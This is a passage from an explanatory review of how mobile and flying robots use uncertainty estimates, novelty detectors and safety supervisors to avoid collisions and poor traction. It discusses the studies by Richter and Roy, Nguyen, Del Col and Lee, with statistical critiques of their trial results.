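Their robot drove 50 per cent faster than the safe baseline in familiar types of environment, which shortens a trip by a third. If only half of a route is familiar, the robot saves a sixth of the time and its average speed rises by 20 per cent. In an entirely unfamiliar building, it should gain nothing. The 50 per cent figure therefore mainly measures the value of the collision predictor, but it also shows that the detector did not trigger often enough in familiar places to cancel the gain.

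Safety in unfamiliar places depends on whether the detector triggers when it should. The survey *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) reports that the switch reduced collisions, but gives no numbers.

A novelty score performed weakly on McAllister and colleagues' recorded drives, but it may still be useful for Richter and Roy's robot. McAllister's car could ask for help only for a limited share of the time, and requests in harmless moments used up that allowance. Richter and Roy's robot can drive cautiously through a whole building if necessary. Switching to cautious driving unnecessarily slows it somewhat, while failing to switch when needed could cause a crash.

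### Learning the new building

The cautious policy also lets the robot gather training data safely in the new place. The robot labels the data itself and retrains, so environments of that type become familiar and it can drive faster in them. Richter reports that the system can start with no training and gradually expand the range of familiar environments.

The detector and the collision predictor may learn at different rates. Suppose the autoencoder needs a hundred images to reconstruct a new corridor well, but the predictor needs a thousand to recognise the obstacles in it. After a few hundred images the detector would stop triggering, and the robot would speed up too soon. Disagreement within an ensemble of collision predictors avoids this mismatch because it comes from the predictors themselves.

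More data can also improve the novelty detector. *Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection* (2020) trained a detector on increasing amounts of colour and depth data and found that it became better at detecting anomalies at low false-alarm rates. A robot that retrains after each outing could drive cautiously less often without missing more unfamiliar scenes, if its new recordings are equally useful.

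### Flying robots with uncertain speed

Nguyen and colleagues' planner for a small flying robot raises the estimated risk of a motion primitive when the prediction for it is uncertain, rather than using a separate cautious policy. They trained the system entirely in simulation, then flew the robot in two unfamiliar real places: building corridors with obstacles and a narrow, rather dark underground mine near Trondheim in Norway.

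The robot has neither a map nor an estimate of its position. It uses a depth image, in which each pixel gives a distance, and estimates of its forward speed and turning rate. These estimates can be poor in the dark because the robot derives them partly from a camera.

The network predicts a collision probability p_i for each of H future steps, and the planner adds them up as

c = Σ p_i·e^(−λ(i−1))

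so that earlier collisions count more. With λ = 0.1, a collision probability at step 11 counts 0.37 times as much as the same probability at step 1.

To account for errors in speed and turning rate, the group uses the Unscented Transform, a method that runs a calculation on a few chosen inputs instead of many random ones. For two uncertain quantities, it needs five inputs: the best estimate and two variations of each quantity. The weighted results give the mean and variance of the primitive's cost.

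The planner repeats this with N different dropout masks, each of which silences a different set of units in the image-processing part of the network. If mask j gives a mean cost m_j and a variance s_j, and M is the average of the m_j, the final cost is

C = M + α·√V, where V = (1/N)·Σ[s_j + (m_j − M)²]

The number α is the uncertainty weight. The s_j measure the effect of errors in speed and turning rate, while the differences between the m_j measure model uncertainty.

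Suppose three masks give mean costs of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and α is 2. If the robot knows its speed exactly, V is 0.0067 and the final cost is 0.46. If speed errors add a variance of 0.01 under each mask, the final cost rises to 0.56. This is a sensible way to rank movements, but the total does not show whether the robot needs more training data or a better speed sensor.

The group splits the network into parts to save computation. With 10 masks and 100 primitives, for instance, the planner has to evaluate 5,000 combinations of mask, speed estimate and primitive, but the computationally heavy image-processing part needs to run only 10 times, once for each mask.

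The planner discards every primitive whose final cost exceeds the lowest by more than a fixed amount, then chooses the remaining one closest to the direction of the goal. Unlike the task penalties of Kahn and colleagues and of Lütjens and colleagues, this rule limits how much additional risk the robot can take to move toward the goal.

However, the limit is relative to the cost of the safest movement. If the limit is 0.2 and the safest movement in a familiar corridor has a cost of 0.1, the planner considers movements with costs up to 0.3. If the safest movement in an unfamiliar mine has a cost of 1.5, it considers movements with costs up to 1.7. No cost is high enough to force the robot to stop, so uncertainty that affects every movement equally does not change its behaviour.

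Nguyen and colleagues handled missing depth readings separately. Reflective surfaces can leave holes in a depth image, and these can look like openings. All the dropout masks receive the same faulty image, so the network may mistake a hole for an opening under every mask. Nguyen and colleagues therefore filtered the images and trained the network to avoid very narrow gaps, using artificial obstacles with holes that were too small for the robot or just large enough.

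On simulated validation data, the network identified 97.4 per cent of collisions, and 98.3 per cent of its collision predictions were correct. These figures show that it learned the simulator well, but they do not measure the share of collisions it would miss in a real mine.

### Kahn's later systems

Gregory Kahn, the first author of the 2017 experiments, later worked with Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine on two navigation systems, BADGR and LaND, which extended the learned predictor to more kinds of event. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the networks in this line of work predict the probability of events such as collisions, bumpy ground or a person taking over control.

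The uncertainty term appears not to have lasted as well. Nguyen and colleagues based their network on one of these systems but replaced its image-processing part with one that included dropout layers, partly to estimate model uncertainty. This suggests, but does not prove, that the earlier network had no such estimate.

Nguyen and colleagues instead criticise the systems for combining progress towards the goal and collision avoidance in a single reward, which can be unsafe if progress outweighs avoidance. Their own selection rule, which removes risky primitives before it considers the goal, addresses this problem whether or not the risk includes disagreement.

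### Sixty metres through a forest

Del Col and colleagues provide the most detailed flight record. They developed Nguyen and colleagues' approach further for dense forests near Helsinki and adopted a depth-image encoder from *Semantically-enhanced Deep Collision Prediction for Autonomous Navigation using Aerial Robots* (Kulkarni, Nguyen and Alexis, 2023). The encoder compresses each depth image into 128 numbers, and its training gives extra weight to thin obstacles such as branches, which an ordinary autoencoder tends to lose.

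Del Col and colleagues' planner uses only the average prediction of its three collision networks. If one network detects a branch and predicts a risk of 0.9 while the other two predict 0.1, the planner treats the risk as 0.37, just as it would if all three had predicted 0.37. The group uses the Unscented Transform to account for errors in the robot's estimated motion, but describes the result as a better estimate of the expected risk and adds no penalty for its spread.

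In tests, the networks occasionally proposed unsafe movements, especially in new or very cluttered surroundings, so the group did not rely on the average alone. They added a supervisor, a program that checks the depth image directly and blocks any movement towards a nearby obstacle.

The supervisor divides the image into sectors and marks a sector as blocked if too many of its pixels are closer than a minimum distance. It then blocks neighbouring sectors to leave room for the robot. If the robot's radius including a safety margin is r and the obstacle is at distance d, the blocked zone extends by an angle of

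arctan(r/d)

on each side. With a radius of 0.3 metres, that is about 17 degrees for an obstacle 1 metre away and 9 degrees at 2 metres. The check does not depend on any training data, so an unfamiliar tree is no harder for it than a familiar one, as long as the camera measures the tree's distance.

Each test flight covered about 60 metres, and the group flew each combination of system, forest and speed 15 times. The original system is a later version of Nguyen and colleagues' 2022 planner that already used the encoder for thin obstacles. The retrained system is the same planner after further training for forests. The measured speeds are averages from the robot's own motion estimates.

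| System | Forest | Target speed (m/s) | Measured speed (m/s) | Flights completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Difficult | 1.0 | 1.01 | 5 of 15 |
| Retrained | Difficult | 1.0 | 1.00 | 8 of 15 |
| New | Difficult | 1.0 | 0.90 | 15 of 15 |
| New | Difficult | 1.3 | 1.10 | 15 of 15 |
| New | Medium | 1.0 | 0.96 | 15 of 15 |
| New | Very difficult | 1.0 | 0.90 | 12 of 15 |

The improvement in the difficult forest is far too large to be due to chance. The new system flew about 10 per cent slower than the original at the same target speed, but its lower speed is not the main explanation, because it also completed every flight at a measured speed of 1.10 m/s.

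It is much harder to tell which change was responsible. Besides the supervisor, Del Col and colleagues added sideways movement, a rule against indecisive turning, a filter that fills gaps in the depth image and a better motion estimator. They also raised the planning rate from 4 to 10 times per second and trained the networks to stay farther from obstacles. They call the supervisor essential but did not test the new system without it.

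Successful flight at low speed did not require a learned predictor. An earlier system by some of the same researchers, which used a laser scanner and built a map, completed all 15 flights in the difficult forest at a measured speed of 0.75 m/s, but only 5 at 1.3 m/s. The new system flew at speeds between these two, so the results do not show which system would do better at the same speed.

The forests were partly familiar. The group chose simulated trunks and branches that resembled those in Finnish forests, and had used the difficult forest in several earlier studies. They designed some of the changes in the new system to correct problems seen in those flights. The very difficult forest is a better test of how the new system copes with new conditions, and it was the only forest in which the system failed.

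### Branches that the camera missed

The three failed flights ended after 17, 20 and 43 metres. Del Col and colleagues attribute these failures to collisions or an inability to continue safely, but do not say how many were collisions. They consider depth sensing the main limitation, because thin branches often produced noisy readings or none, which sometimes made the predicted risk too low.

The number of trees was a poor guide to the difficulty of the flight. The very difficult forest had fewer trees than the difficult one, about 2,000 per hectare compared with 2,220, but its branches were longer, thinner and more irregular, and many were too thin for the camera to detect reliably.

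A penalty for disagreement might not have prevented these failures. If a branch does not appear in the depth image, all three networks receive an image of free space, and nothing would make their predictions differ unless something else in the image were unusual. The supervisor cannot detect the branch either, so its "formal guarantee of safety" can apply only to obstacles that appear in the depth image.

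If a branch appears as only a few scattered pixels, however, one network might detect it and another might miss it. Their disagreement could then be useful, and averaging their predictions would hide some of it. Del Col and colleagues recorded depth images, motion estimates and control inputs during the flights. Running the three networks on those recordings would show whether their predictions diverged before the failures, without further crashes.

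Fifteen flights are too few to estimate a low failure rate. Even with no failures in 15 flights, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the failure rate is 18 per cent. With 3 failures in 15, the 95 per cent confidence interval is 4 to 48 per cent. If 3 failures occurred at random among the 30 flights in the medium and very difficult forests, all 3 would fall in the very difficult forest about one time in nine. The group's explanation for the difference is plausible, but the counts alone do not establish it.

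### Predicting grip instead of collisions

On rough ground, a robot can fail without hitting anything. *Continual Learning for Traversability Prediction with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble to predict traction for a four-wheeled robot. It defines traction as the ratio of actual to commanded speed, with a separate ratio for turning. If the robot is commanded to drive at 1 m/s but moves at 0.6 m/s, its forward traction is 0.6.

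A robot can label every second of its driving by comparing its commands with its measured motion, but a collision predictor can learn what precedes a crash only from the much rarer recordings that contain one.

Five small networks receive the robot's speed and a description of the ground beneath each wheel, derived from a stereo camera's colour images and depth readings. Each network predicts a mean and a variance for the traction. The total variance is the average of the five variances plus the variance of the five means, so it includes both irreducible uncertainty and model uncertainty.

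The planner then minimises a cost of the form

w₁·(distance to the goal) + w₂·σ² + w₃·|1 − μ|

summed over the next three seconds, where μ is the mean predicted traction and σ² is the total variance. The last term discourages slipping. The planner compares 1,024 possible command sequences ten times per second.

Adding the two kinds of uncertainty makes the robot avoid unpredictable ground as well as unfamiliar ground. Suppose the networks predict mean tractions of 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.3 on grass, each with a variance of 0.01. The overall mean is 0.8 and the total variance is 0.15. The robot gets the same penalty for crossing loose gravel on which all five networks predict a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.15. More recordings could lead the robot to cross the grass, but should not change how it treats the gravel.

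The planner also uses the mean traction to predict where the robot will go. On the grass in this example, it would predict that a command to drive at 1 m/s for three seconds moves the robot 2.4 metres, although the individual networks' predictions range from 0.6 to 3.9 metres. The variance makes the planner less likely to choose the route, but does not widen the area it checks along the route.

The off-road planner in *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* has no such penalty. That suits a vehicle in an open field, where slipping may be harmless, but it requires information about nearby obstacles.

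### Forgetting what is unfamiliar

Lee and colleagues mainly study what happens when a robot retrains in one place after another. Networks that train only on the latest recordings tend to lose what they learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Kahn and colleagues' robots avoided this by retraining on all their recordings, but a robot with little storage may not be able to keep them all.

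Lee and colleagues train a second model to generate artificial examples of terrain from earlier places. Their procedure for each new place is as follows:

1. The generator produces descriptions of terrain like that in its earlier training, and the old ensemble predicts the traction for each.
2. The ensemble retrains on the new recordings while also trying to reproduce the old predictions for the artificial examples.
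3. The system discards artificial examples for which the old ensemble was too uncertain, since they probably do not resemble real terrain from earlier places.
4. The generator retrains on the new recordings and the remaining artificial examples.

The group collected about ten minutes of driving data in each of five places: an asphalt trail in a park, gravel by a river, sand, a bicycle path and a forest. They trained the system on data from each place in that order, then sent the robot back to the park. The park data included only driving on the asphalt, so the robot was supposed to reach its goal without driving onto the grass.

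They tested each method three times. The labels in the table describe how each method tries to preserve its earlier learning.

| Method | Reached the goal | Avoided the grass |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all recordings | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Keeps selected recordings | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Uses only new recordings | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Reproduces old predictions on new recordings | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Artificial examples, none discarded | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
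| Artificial examples, uncertain ones discarded | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the unsuccessful methods incorrectly estimated uncertainty about the grass. If so, retraining can worsen uncertainty estimates as well as predictions. A robot that correctly avoided an unfamiliar surface after its first training might drive onto it after learning about several other places, even though it still has no experience of that surface.

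Each method had only three trials. One method avoided the grass in all three of its trials and another in none of its three, but chance alone would produce a split this large in the first method's favour one time in 20. The evidence for discarding uncertain examples rather than keeping them is weaker still, at 3 of 3 against 1 of 3.

The group also measured prediction quality over ten training sessions, using a loss that falls as the predicted traction and variance fit the test recordings better. After training on all five places, the loss for the park had risen by 2.56 when the networks trained only on new recordings, by 1.45 with the proposed method, and by 0.76 when they trained on all recordings. The proposed method reduced forgetting considerably, but keeping all the recordings worked much better. For five places and less than an hour of driving, storing the recordings may be the simpler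 solution.

Better memory also came with worse predictions in the new places. On the sand, for example, the loss immediately after training was −0.25 with the proposed method and −0.57 with new recordings only (lower is better). A robot using the proposed method may therefore need to drive more in each new place to predict equally well there.

Lee and colleagues compare three other recent adaptive systems that predict from camera images. One models epistemic (model) uncertainty, one models only irreducible uncertainty, and one models neither. A system can learn quickly from new terrain without recognising it as new.

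### Testing the uncertainty term outdoors

The trials in the park do not show how much the variance penalty contributed, because every method had the same kind of probabilistic output and differed only in how it learned. Setting w₂ to zero in the successful system would show whether the robot still avoided the grass. It might if the networks predicted poor grip there, because the last term of the cost function would then keep it on the asphalt.

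Staying off the grass is also an imperfect measure of safety. The robot fails the test if it takes a short, harmless detour across a lawn, and would pass if it avoided a ditch by luck. To measure the safety benefit, the group would need to test the robot on some unfamiliar surfaces that it can cross and others where it gets stuck. A good uncertainty penalty should make the robot get stuck less often without adding too many detours.

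A similar comparison in the forest would require many flights. Suppose a penalty for disagreement cuts the failure rate from 20 to 10 per cent. Researchers would need about 200 flights with the penalty and 200 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the 5 per cent significance level. Del Col and colleagues' study, which is large for this kind of work, reports 90 flights across all systems and forests.

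Researchers could reduce that number by choosing difficult routes and flying each one with both versions in random order, so that differences between routes or in the light do not favour either version. They could also record how close the robot came to each obstacle, which provides information on every flight instead of only on those that fail. This would require a separate sensor, because the robot's depth camera cannot measure the distance to a branch it did not detect.
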